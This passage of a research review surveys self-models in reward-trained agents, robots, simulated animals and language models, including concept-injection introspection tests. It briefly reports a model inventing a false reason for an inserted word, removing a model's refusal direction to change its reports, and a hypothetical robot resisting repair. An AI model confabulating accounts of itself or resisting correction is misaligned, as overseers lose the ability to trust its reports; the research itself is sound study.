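These studies draw on attention schema theory, which holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called the attention schema. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested whether such a model helps an agent trained on reward. The agent had to catch a falling ball with a paddle on a 10 × 10 grid full of visual noise. It could see clearly only inside a movable 3 × 3 spotlight, and it earned points for keeping the spotlight on the ball and for catching the ball. A second grid, the agent's attention schema, showed where the spotlight was.

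After 150,000 games, agents with this map scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking. Their performance dropped sharply when the map was switched off. That drop could be due to unfamiliar input, but agents trained without the map from the start reached only about 0.4. The results were consistent over five runs. The agents could have located the spotlight without the map, because it was the one clear patch in the noise. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one trained for longer, might have learned to do so.

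The experiment shows that agents trained on reward can use a self-model that the designers supply. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that a built-in attention schema also improves coordination among agents. Neither study shows that reward training would produce such a model if the designers didn't supply it.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the map with a black square that the agent could move freely. Nothing tied the square to the spotlight after the start of each game. The agent had no other memory, so it could use the square to store information. The table gives the average scores when each pixel outside the spotlight had a 50% chance of being black.

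| Version of the agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square always shows the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent that controlled the square did as well as one with an accurate map, although its square didn't copy the spotlight exactly. A classifier could find the centre of the spotlight from the visible scene 60% of the time, and from the scene and the square together 81% of the time. So reward training produced a partial representation of the agent's own attention without a prediction loss or labels for that attention.

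The designers made this easier. The square was the same size as the spotlight, began each game in the same place and could only move down or diagonally down, as the spotlight did. Even when the square moved at random, it alone revealed the spotlight's position 40% of the time, compared with 61% when the agent controlled it.

The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise, where the spotlight was hard to locate from the scene. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and moving the square at random did little harm. We would expect this if training on reward produces a self-model only when the task requires one. But Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so some of the pattern could be chance variation between agents. The square also carried information about the spotlight even when the agent barely needed it. This may be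 because a single network moves both in response to the same ball, so their positions would be correlated even if the agent did not use the connection.

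## Experiments on simulated and physical bodies

Researchers can damage a robot's leg to test directly whether its self-model updates. Robots have passed this test when their designers gave them a self-model as a separate component. Some agents without such a component also show signs of a self-model, but the researchers who studied them have not yet changed the agents' bodies.

### Robots that learn a model of their own body

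In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot and gave it a description of its parts but not of how they fitted together. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then chose its next movement by looking for one for which its best candidates predicted different tilts. Suppose one candidate has a leg at the front and another has it at the side. If both predict a tilt of 5° from bending the knee, but one predicts 10° and the other 2° from raising the hip, then raising the hip once will probably help to choose between them, while bending the knee won't.

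When the researchers removed part of a leg, the model's predictions stopped matching the robot's movements. The robot repeated the process, arrived at a model with a damaged leg, and used it to find a new way to walk. The self-model learned only from prediction, but the search for a new gait needed an outside score for how far the robot would travel. Byrnes proposes the same division for the brain.

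Later robots needed less help to model their own bodies. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm move at random and trained a neural network to predict the results, without giving it the arm's shape. When they replaced one piece of the arm with a deformed one, the prediction errors revealed the change and the network could learn the new body. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues filmed an arm with several cameras and trained a network to predict, from the arm's joint angles, whether it would occupy a given point in space. The arm could use this model to plan movements and to detect and recover from damage. More recent systems work out a robot's structure from physical interaction, or from touch and sensed joint positions.

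These self-models are stable in the sense used here, because they serve more than one task and update when the body changes. But as Jhunjhunwala and colleagues point out, most such work keeps the self-model separate from the rest of the controller. The designers included a self-model and specified which signals were the robot's own commands. The results show that prediction can train a self-model and keep it up to date, but not that an agent trained on prediction would form one if its designers had not built in a place for it.

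### Curiosity about one's own errors

Looking for movements on which several models disagree is a form of curiosity, and other researchers have made curiosity an agent's only drive. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a ten-metre-square room with up to two objects. The agent could move, turn and push objects within two metres. One network, the world model, learned about the effects of these actions. A second, which Haber and colleagues call the self-model, received the last two camera images and a proposed action, and predicted the size of the world model's errors over the next few steps.

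The agent favoured actions that it expected to cause large errors. If σ(a) is the total error the self-model predicts after action a, the agent chose a with probability proportional to

exp(β · σ(a))

where β sets how strongly it preferred large errors. Suppose β is 1, and the self-model predicts a total error of 3 for pushing a cone and 0.5 for turning to the wall. The agent is then e²·⁵ ≈ 12 times as likely to push the cone. With this drive, the agent first learned to predict its own motion, then began to seek out objects, and eventually gathered them together.

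This self-model predicts only the world model's errors, so it is much narrower than a model of a body. It has to reflect the agent's policy to some extent, because the error a few steps from now depends on what the agent does in the meantime. It also keeps learning from the world model's latest errors. But much of what it learns could be about the room. A rule such as "errors are large when an object is in view" would predict errors well without representing the agent's size or how it moves.

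In one version, the world model must infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This makes it closer to a model of what the agent itself causes than the component called the self-model is. It can't always infer the action, because when the agent presses an object straight into the floor, nothing moves and the images don't show how hard it pushed. An agent that seeks out the world model's errors could keep pressing forever, since these errors would persist.

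### Noticing that an action has stopped working

An agent can also compare what its actions do now with what they used to do. Real zebrafish larvae behave as if they make this comparison. When an experimenter holds a larva's head still and shows it a moving pattern, the larva swims hard for a while, gives up when swimming doesn't change what it sees, and later tries again.

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, reproduced this with a simulated fish. The fish first learned a predictive model of swimming freely. Keller and colleagues froze this model and fixed the fish's head in place, while a new model learned what swimming did in these conditions. The fish's intrinsic reward depended on how far the two models' predictions differed:

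mismatch = ‖new prediction − old prediction‖²

reward = |running average of the mismatch − current mismatch|

For example, suppose the old model predicts that a tail beat will shift the view by 4 units and the new one predicts no shift. The mismatch is 16 while the fish swims. If both models predict the same view while it rests, the mismatch is 0. After a long swim, the running average is close to 16, so swimming earns almost nothing and resting earns a reward. After a long rest, the average is close to 0, so swimming earns a reward again.

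The simulated fish settled into a cycle of swimming and resting. With four other curiosity rewards, it ended up either always active or always passive. The internal activity of the fish that alternated matched recordings from the cells of real larvae almost as closely as recordings from different larvae matched one another.

The frozen model is a self-model of causation, and this experiment shows why keeping an old self-model can be useful. With only the new model, the fish would learn that swimming has no effect and would have no record that it ever had one. The fish can detect the change by comparing the two models, but it can't tell from this whether the change is in its tail or in the world.

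However, Keller and colleagues built in both models and the comparison between them, and they used some outside rewards in training. The old model learned from a fish that had been rewarded for holding its position against a current and then resting. In the later stage, they also penalised effort to encourage the fish to try being passive. The match with real larvae supports their theory of why the animals give up, but it doesn't show whether the simulated fish represents itself.

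### Acting to keep the body familiar

An agent could instead learn what its body normally feels like and act to keep it feeling that way. In active inference, designers usually specify which observations an agent prefers, but in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025), a simulated infant learns these preferences. Its "self-prior" records how often it has experienced each combination of sensations, and the infant prefers the frequent ones.

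In the simpler of two simulations, the infant's right hand could be in any of five positions, three of them over touch sensors on its left arm. During 10,000 random movements, the infant learned that touch normally comes from wherever the hand is. Kim and colleagues then put a sticker on the arm, which set off a sensor where the hand wasn't. The infant moved its hand to the sticker, which made the combination of sensations familiar again. Before learning the self-prior, it had ignored the sticker.

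Kim and colleagues then left the sticker in one place for another 20,000 random movements. After this, the infant no longer reached for the sticker consistently, but it did if they moved the sticker somewhere else. The sticker had by then been present for two thirds of the infant's experience, so an arm without a sticker had become less familiar than an arm with one. A robot with the same drive might come to prefer a limp if it had limped for long enough, and might resist repair.

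The self-prior is separate from the model that predicts the results of actions, so an agent could correct its predictions without changing what it prefers. But only the predictive model represents what the infant causes, and Kim and colleagues supplied that model in full for this simulation.

In the second simulation, the infant learned both models. It had a jointed arm and an 80 × 30 grid of touch sensors, and it again reached for the sticker and kept touching it until it came off. Kim and colleagues ran the test 64 times, with eight trained agents in eight settings each. Here the infant's preference came partly from the researchers' choice of training data. About half of its recorded episodes included a sticker, but the researchers trained the self-prior on a selection in which only about 5% did, in effect deciding that an arm without a sticker was normal.

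### Predicting a fly's next turn

An agent with a self-model of policy should carry some sign of what it will do next. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in a simulated fruit fly. Earlier recordings from real flies had shown brain activity that weakly predicts whether a fly will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

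Kutscher and colleagues trained the same kind of network in the same simulated fly body on 20 different intrinsic objectives. Ten times a second, the network selected one of seven ready-made behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The researchers then froze the weights and held the fly in place, without sight or smell, on a ball that it could turn with its legs. They tested whether a classifier could predict the direction of each turn from the network's activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier.

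Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, so the classifier had nothing to distinguish. For eight of the other 11, the classifier scored at or close to chance (50%). The table compares the remaining three with real flies. It also shows how well a classifier did when given only the fly's speed and turning rate over the same period, or only the body sensations the network received as input.

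| Source of the prediction | Real flies | DIAYN | NGU | γ-progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 66.5% | 82.1% | 65.4% | 60.3% |
| Earlier movement | 60.5% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Body sensations | not tested | 79.1% | 67.2% | 50.8% |

NGU rewards novelty, and γ-progress rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. With both methods, the fly's earlier movement predicted its turns better than its internal activity did. Of the three methods, only DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") produced a fly whose internal activity was the best predictor of its turns, and body sensations predicted them nearly as well.

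A DIAYN agent receives a number from 1 to 50, called a skill, as an extra input. A second network looks at the agent's sensations and guesses the skill. If q is the probability it gives to the correct one, the reward in bits is

r = log₂ q + log₂ 50.

The reward is zero if the second network assigns equal probability to all 50 skills, and log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits if it assigns probability 1 to the correct one. The agent therefore learns to behave differently for each skill, for example by turning mostly left for one and mostly right for another.

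Each 30-minute test used a single skill, which may explain most of the result. If a skill makes the fly turn left nine times out of ten, a classifier that identifies the skill can predict turns with 90% accuracy, however far ahead they are. The balance of left and right turns varied widely between tests, so some of the trained skills were probably this one-sided. The classifier was also trained and scored on turns from the same nine tests, so it could succeed by recognising which test a turn came from.

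Some of the real flies turned mostly in one direction. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. A classifier that used only the fly's identity, and always chose that fly's more common direction, would score about 61% on the same measure. That is not far below the 66.5% that the actual classifier achieved, though it is unclear whether that classifier could distinguish the flies by their brain activity.

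The training also makes a long-range plan unlikely. The agents learned in five-second episodes, so nothing rewarded them for remembering a decision for eight seconds or more. They don't have to remember a skill, because the network receives it again at every step. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects a continuing strategy more than individual movements. Information about one's own strategy is still a modest self-model of policy, but the designers supplied the skill label. Predicting the agent's turns within a single skill would better test whether it represents anything more.

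The four agents trained on versions of empowerment did badly, but this is weak evidence about whether empowerment produces self-models. One agent never turned, and another turned only right, about 500 times a minute. The other two scored exactly 50%, but one of them made 10,212 left turns and only 4 right turns, and 4 examples are hardly enough for a classifier to learn what precedes a right turn. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each agent only once, so another run with the same objective might have behaved differently.

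### One body and three rewards

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues trained their robots on outside rewards and added no self-model. For walking, they used the simulator's standard reward for moving forward and staying upright, with a penalty for effort. For wiggling, they rewarded turning on the spot. The reward for bobbing was

r = β · max(v_up, 0) − λ₁‖v_side‖ − λ₂‖Δa‖²

where v_up is upward speed, v_side is horizontal speed, Δa is the change in the motor commands from one step to the next, and β, λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. None of the three rewards the robot for predicting or representing its body. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, does add a bonus for varied actions, which counts as intrinsic by Moreno-Bote and colleagues' definition. But the robots that practised a single behaviour received this bonus too, so it can't explain the difference between the two groups.

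The main experiment used a four-legged robot. In ten runs with different random seeds, it went through 50 cycles of walking, wiggling and bobbing, and switched to the next behaviour when its performance levelled off. Only the policy network's weights carried over. In eight control runs, the robot practised only walking for the same number of training phases. Other controls only wiggled or only bobbed.

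To find a persistent part, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues fed the same set of observations to the networks saved after each phase. They divided each layer into groups by linking neurons with similar activity. They called the largest group the "self" and everything else the "task" part. They then matched each neuron with its closest counterpart after the next change of behaviour, and measured how much its activity and its similarity to other neurons had changed.

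Over 916 changes of behaviour, all after the fifteenth cycle, the task part changed on average 16.9 percentage points more than the self part. The self part grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In the robots that only walked, the largest group stayed very small, and in the first layer it changed about as much as the rest of the network.

The 16.9-point gap is between two parts of the same networks, so it doesn't measure how much varied training adds. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for the gap, but they warn against taking it literally because the changes of behaviour within a run aren't independent. The consistency across ten runs is better evidence. They found the same pattern in six runs with a six-legged robot, and in a robot arm that learned four sets of tasks, with three runs per set. They built a physical version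 of the four-legged robot, but it only replayed movements from the simulation, so they haven't shown that the pattern develops in a robot that learns on real hardware.

### What the stable part does

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tested whether the self part matters by interfering with it while the robot learned its next behaviour. In 594 matched pairs of runs, they froze the weights leading into equal numbers of neurons in either the self part or the task part. The robots with a frozen self part did slightly better, by a median of 1.6%. In 504 other pairs, they reset up to 40 neurons per layer in one part or the other, which destroyed what those neurons had learned. Resetting the self part did more harm, but by a median of only 0.6%.

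The effects of freezing and resetting are probably real but small. When the pairs were resampled, the results pointed in the expected direction 92.7% of the time for freezing and 91.3% for resetting. Comparing ranks within each type of transition, which reduces the influence of differences in reward size, raised support above 99%.

The freezing test also adds less evidence than it seems to, because its result follows largely from the stability the researchers had already measured. Freezing a part that would hardly have changed should do little harm, while freezing one that needs to change should slow learning. Resetting is the better test because it shows whether the robot uses what the neurons have learned.

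The larger problem is that the researchers defined the largest group as the self. They then found that this group was stable and useful, but we would expect that of any machinery the three behaviours share, such as a rhythm for moving the legs or a reflex that stops the robot from tipping over. A network can contain such a reflex without representing the robot's body.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reply that a generic shared backbone would persist through change, but would not also help the same body act in all three behaviours. In their view, the self part does both, and so meets a minimal definition of a self for a robot. But a shared leg rhythm would also do both, so their reply doesn't answer the objection, and their definition can't distinguish a model of the body from a set of useful habits.

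The method might favour large groups. It pairs each neuron with its best available match, and a neuron in a large group of similar neurons has many possible matches. A high score could therefore mean only that another neuron in the group behaves much as the original did. Such a bias could also help explain the weaker result in the control robots, whose largest groups were small. Comparing groups of equal size would help rule it out.

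Even so, the comparison with the control robots shows that varied training changes how a policy network is organised. The change may include a representation of the body. Researchers could check this by lengthening the robot's legs in one test and making the floor more slippery in another. If the self part represents the body, it should change more with the longer legs than with the slippery floor.

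### Varied behaviour and the source of the reward

In the fly study, the agent that sought disagreement between its predictive models made 62,288 right turns and no left turns. Intrinsic objectives therefore do not reliably produce more varied behaviour than task rewards, though they are often said to. Disagreement did help Bongard and colleagues' robot, but that robot compared possible versions of its own body and used the best one to plan, whereas the simulated fly only received a reward for going where its models disagreed.

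In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) found similar differences in a grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that sought information explored the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. An agent that sought empowerment stayed where it started and learned almost nothing about the ice, even though its reward depended entirely on what it could control. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the places it couldn't control. Mantiuk and colleagues didn't look for self-models, but the three agents would have had very different chances to learn what their actions do.

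The range of things an agent does may matter more than where its reward comes from. The best evidence is the contrast Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found between their main robots and the single-behaviour controls. DIAYN fits the same pattern, because it trains one network to behave in many ways in a single body. But giving an agent many skills doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will vary. VIC and VALOR, two other methods in the fly study, also gave the network skills to tell apart, yet one of these agents turned only right and the other hardly turned at all. Neither method produced activity that predicted turns.

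None of these experiments changes only the source of the reward. Kutscher and colleagues came closest, by training one more fly on an outside reward for finding the source of a smell. It had the same body and network as the others, but it learned in different surroundings and made only a fifth as many decisions during training. It then made 10,541 turns on the ball, all to the right, so the classifier couldn't score it. Four of the agents with intrinsic rewards also turned only right, so this failure can't be attributed to the outside reward.

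## Language models: noticing their own internal states before and after preference training

Language models allow a closer comparison of training signals than robots and simulated animals have so far, because some developers publish a copy of the network from the end of each training stage. Researchers can give the same test to the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to later versions of it. The OLMo models suit this well because versions are available from each stage: text prediction, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning. The stages come in a fixed order, so a change that appears after DPO might also depend on the fine-tuning before it. Researchers can check this by applying DPO directly to the base model.

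### Injecting a thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the main test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activity at one layer just before it answered, and subtracted the average activity for other words. In a new conversation he added the result back in:

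h′ = h + α · v

where h is the model's activity at that layer, v is the vector for bread, and α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" in this way, and asks the model whether it detects one and what it is about.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which were needed because a model that always answers "yes" would catch every injection. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. Injecting the same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

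Most trials still failed. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey also tested some base models. They often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none named the concept more often than it gave a false alarm. He concluded that post-training is key, but the Claude models differ in too many ways to show which part of it matters.

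### Which stage makes the difference

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the test on models whose training stages are public. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one. These rates are not far from half, which is how often a system that only continues transcripts, and has no information about the particular trial, should write "yes", because the prompt had said that half the trials would contain an injection. The finished version of Gemma reported an injection 38.2 percentage points more often in trials with one than in trials without one.

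The table shows the same difference for OLMo-3.1-32B. The first two rows are the released models, and the others are versions that Macar and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs of answers.

| Training | Hits minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released model after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on the fine-tuned model | +14.4 |
| DPO straight on the base model | +8.4 |
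| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

A negative score means that the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. The scoring may explain some of this. It counted incoherent answers as "no", and a strong injection can make a model incoherent, so a model that often says "yes" would lose some of its correct detections.

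DPO differs from supervised training in what it does with the rejected answer. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed scale. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected answer's by 5 cuts the loss to 0.31. Raising both by 5 leaves it at 0.69. Supervised training rewards any rise in the probability of the preferred answer, even if a worse answer becomes just as likely.

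Macar and colleagues conclude that this contrast is the main cause. Their evidence is that a different contrastive loss gave +14.3, while supervised training on the same preferred answers failed. But the shuffled version keeps the contrast and still scores about zero, and the swapped version contrasts the answers consistently and scores lowest. The contrast seems to work only when it favours the better answer, so the outside judgment matters too.

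The subject of the answers matters much less. Training only on multilingual pairs gave +14.9 and training only on mathematics gave +7.8, so the training data evidently didn't have to include examples about the model's own internal states.

Preference training differs from both plain prediction and training on reward from an environment. When it uses fixed pairs of answers, the loop is open because the model's outputs don't affect its later training data. The OLMo result therefore suggests that detecting injections doesn't require a closed loop, at least in a model already trained on a lot of text about minds and AI systems. It doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning either, since DPO had brought false alarms close to zero before that stage began.

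The Gemma results are a reason for caution. After DPO, the Gemma base model scored only +4.6, far below the finished model's +38.2. With β = 0.1, the setting that worked best for OLMo, it scored −4.9. Most of Gemma's ability must come from some other part of its post-training, which Macar and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

### From the injection to the answer

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection changes the finished Gemma model's answer. They used an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's computation into "features" that each respond to a particular pattern. They call the features in later layers that push the model towards answering "No" gates. The most important gate is most active when there is no injection.

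A very large number of other features respond to the injection just after the layer where it enters. Each of these "evidence carriers" is sensitive to a disturbance in one direction. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others are more general. Together they suppress the gates. If they suppress them enough, the model stops giving its default "No" and can report the injection.

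When the researchers reset the gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates had less effect on naming the thought. When the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates cut correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injected thought and naming it appear to be largely separate processes.

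A simpler explanation, that some vectors happen to push the model towards "yes", can't account for all of its reports, because reversing such a vector should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

The main gate's response was much weaker in the base model. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training builds the mechanism rather than merely uncovering it. However, they identified the gates by their effect on a "No" answer, and a base model has no default "No" answer for a gate to maintain. The base model might still detect the disturbance without that detection affecting what it writes.

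### A missing ability or a missing speaker

Post-training can also hide what a model detects. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and often to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues compared Gemma's activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that separates the two kinds of request, and removed it from the model. At a fairly low injection strength, detection of injected concepts then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both noticed and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

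Four other models also improved, though OLMo gained only 14.6 points even at its best setting. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activity at one layer. Adding it raised detection by 74.7 points on concepts that weren't in the vector's training data, with no false alarms.

A model's internal activity can also show signs of an injected concept when its output says there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually answered that nothing had been injected, but there was a clear signal of detection in its middle layers, which weakened towards the output. Adding a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6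 percentage points.

A base model may register its internal state and still score poorly. When it continues a transcript in which a researcher questions an AI, the AI is a character that may claim to have noticed something whether or not the network has detected anything. The finished Gemma model has a similar problem when it writes about somebody else. It gave no false alarms when Macar and colleagues reversed or removed the speakers' roles, but it made false claims when they asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state, or presented the test as a story about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. A consistent speaker seems to help make the reports reliable.

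Still, if the base model detected the injection and had even a weak way to express it, we would expect it to answer "yes" slightly more often on injected trials, and it did not. DPO clearly helps OLMo give reports that depend on whether there was an injection, but it is uncertain whether DPO also creates the ability to detect one.

### What the model is detecting

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest that the models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't change its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they also labelled many of these prompts as injections. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

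This failure fits the circuit in Gemma, which combines signs of many different disturbances into one answer. The failure matters for a self-model of causation, which should distinguish states produced by the text from states somebody inserted. But as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could represent its own state accurately without representing where that state came from. They tested models that had already been through post-training, so their results don't show whether preference training improves the distinction.

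Smaller models have a more basic problem. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether it detected an injection, along with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections pushed both answers towards "yes" by almost the same amount (correlation 0.999).

To rule out the effect of a general bias towards "yes", they then injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. At the best setting, the 8-billion-parameter model was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown this ability. However, the model might be choosing whichever sentence stands out, without representing the disturbance as something in its own processing.

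Direct training can produce the skill without preference pairs. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the correct answers to a ten-sentence version of the task. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. They also tested it on a task it hadn't been trained on, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Its average accuracy there rose to at most 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The model did much better at some layers and injection strengths, but the average is weak evidence that it had learned a general way to monitor itself.

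Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven larger models to detect injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, and gave no false alarms on trials without an injection. Contrast between answers therefore isn't necessary when training supplies the correct reports, though it matters for explaining why the ability appears in models that nobody trained on the task. The training also made the models easier to influence with injected vectors, so noticing a disturbance didn't help them resist it.

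Ordinary supervised training can also produce a simple form of self-prediction. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π*, Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. It could then predict its first word when asked, although it hadn't trained on that question. It may have associated each prompt with a word without representing the word as something it was about to produce. Such skills may also be narrow, since *Strangers to Themselves* reports no broad transfer from one kind of self-prediction to another.

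### Recognising its own text

Before concept injection, researchers mostly studied situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, by asking it questions. One common test was whether a model could recognise its own writing. The results Lindsey reviews conflict. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do this, and Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance. But Davidson and colleagues found no consistent recognition, because models chose the answer they thought best, whoever had written it.

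Such questions are a poor way to compare a base model with an assistant, because the base model has no consistent speaker to answer them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoid the problem by measuring how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads:

H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. They gave five assistant models the answers that each had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

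They then compared OLMo-3 32B at different stages of training. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more certain about its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After DPO, this difference also appeared in the user's part and in plain text, and reinforcement learning widened it. Supervised imitation is therefore enough for a model to recognize its own text to some extent, although it wasn't enough for reliable reports of injections. As in the injection test, the ability emerged during training on fixed data, before the model learned from the results of its own actions.

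Greater certainty doesn't prove that the model represents itself as the author. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it assigned high probability, and unsurprising text tends to make the next token easier to predict. This happens to some extent in base models too. A network that tracked only how surprising the text had been could show the same increase in certainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of surprise, and changing it changed the model's uncertainty.

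Better evidence comes from tests in which researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether somebody else had written the beginning. It usually answered yes. They then replaced its stored activity for the original question with activity from a conversation in which the user had asked about haggis. Before the replacement, the probability of reporting an outside author ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects, including sport and technology. Afterward, it fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth, although the answer hadn't changed.

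The model apparently compares what it was going to say with what appears in its answer. Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When he inserted the word "bread" into its answer, it called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the answer, it claimed that it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect.

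The stored intention is much like an action copy, since it helps the model tell its own output from somebody else's. This is closer to a self-model of causation than noticing a strange vector is. But both tests used post-trained models, so they don't show which training stage produced the comparison between intention and output. Base models are less committed to a particular answer in advance. When asked to think of a food, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B spread its choices over more foods than the assistant version did, so it had less of an intention to compare with the text.

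### Whether reinforcement learning adds or uncovers abilities

If preference training only teaches a model to report what it already detects, reinforcement learning might work similarly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this for mathematics in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained one set of features on a model's activity before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that they could follow each feature throughout. The features that grew most were related to arithmetic symbols, new steps in the working and the layout of the answer. By adding these features to the starting model's activity, they recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning without doing that training.

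Most of that gain was in formatting. In the main experiment, adding the features raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Another 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning did improve correctness, raising that share from 30.0% to 40.8%.

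The study provides little evidence about what training on prediction alone achieves, because the "base" model in its main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. In a more relevant experiment with a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The earlier model solved about a quarter of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning made correct solutions more likely, but the model could already produce them.

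The same check wouldn't work for concept injection. One success in 64 attempts at a hard problem is some evidence that a model can solve it, because the model is unlikely to guess the answer, but a base model that answers "yes" about 40% of the time will soon report an injection correctly by luck. Naming the concept isn't good evidence either, because a model with a vector for bread added to its activations tends to talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything.

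## Language models: whether self-descriptions match behaviour and hold across contexts

A model could reliably detect a concept injected into its activity and still describe its usual behaviour poorly. A statement such as "I don't give in when users push back" is a claim about thousands of conversations. It also assumes that the speaker stays the same from one conversation to the next, which may not be true of a language model.

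### One model, many characters

A base model can write as a nurse, a pirate or a helpful AI system, depending on the text it is continuing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a simulator and the characters as existing only while it runs. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals and there is no true voice behind the characters, so a user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats shows only that the model can produce a threatening character.

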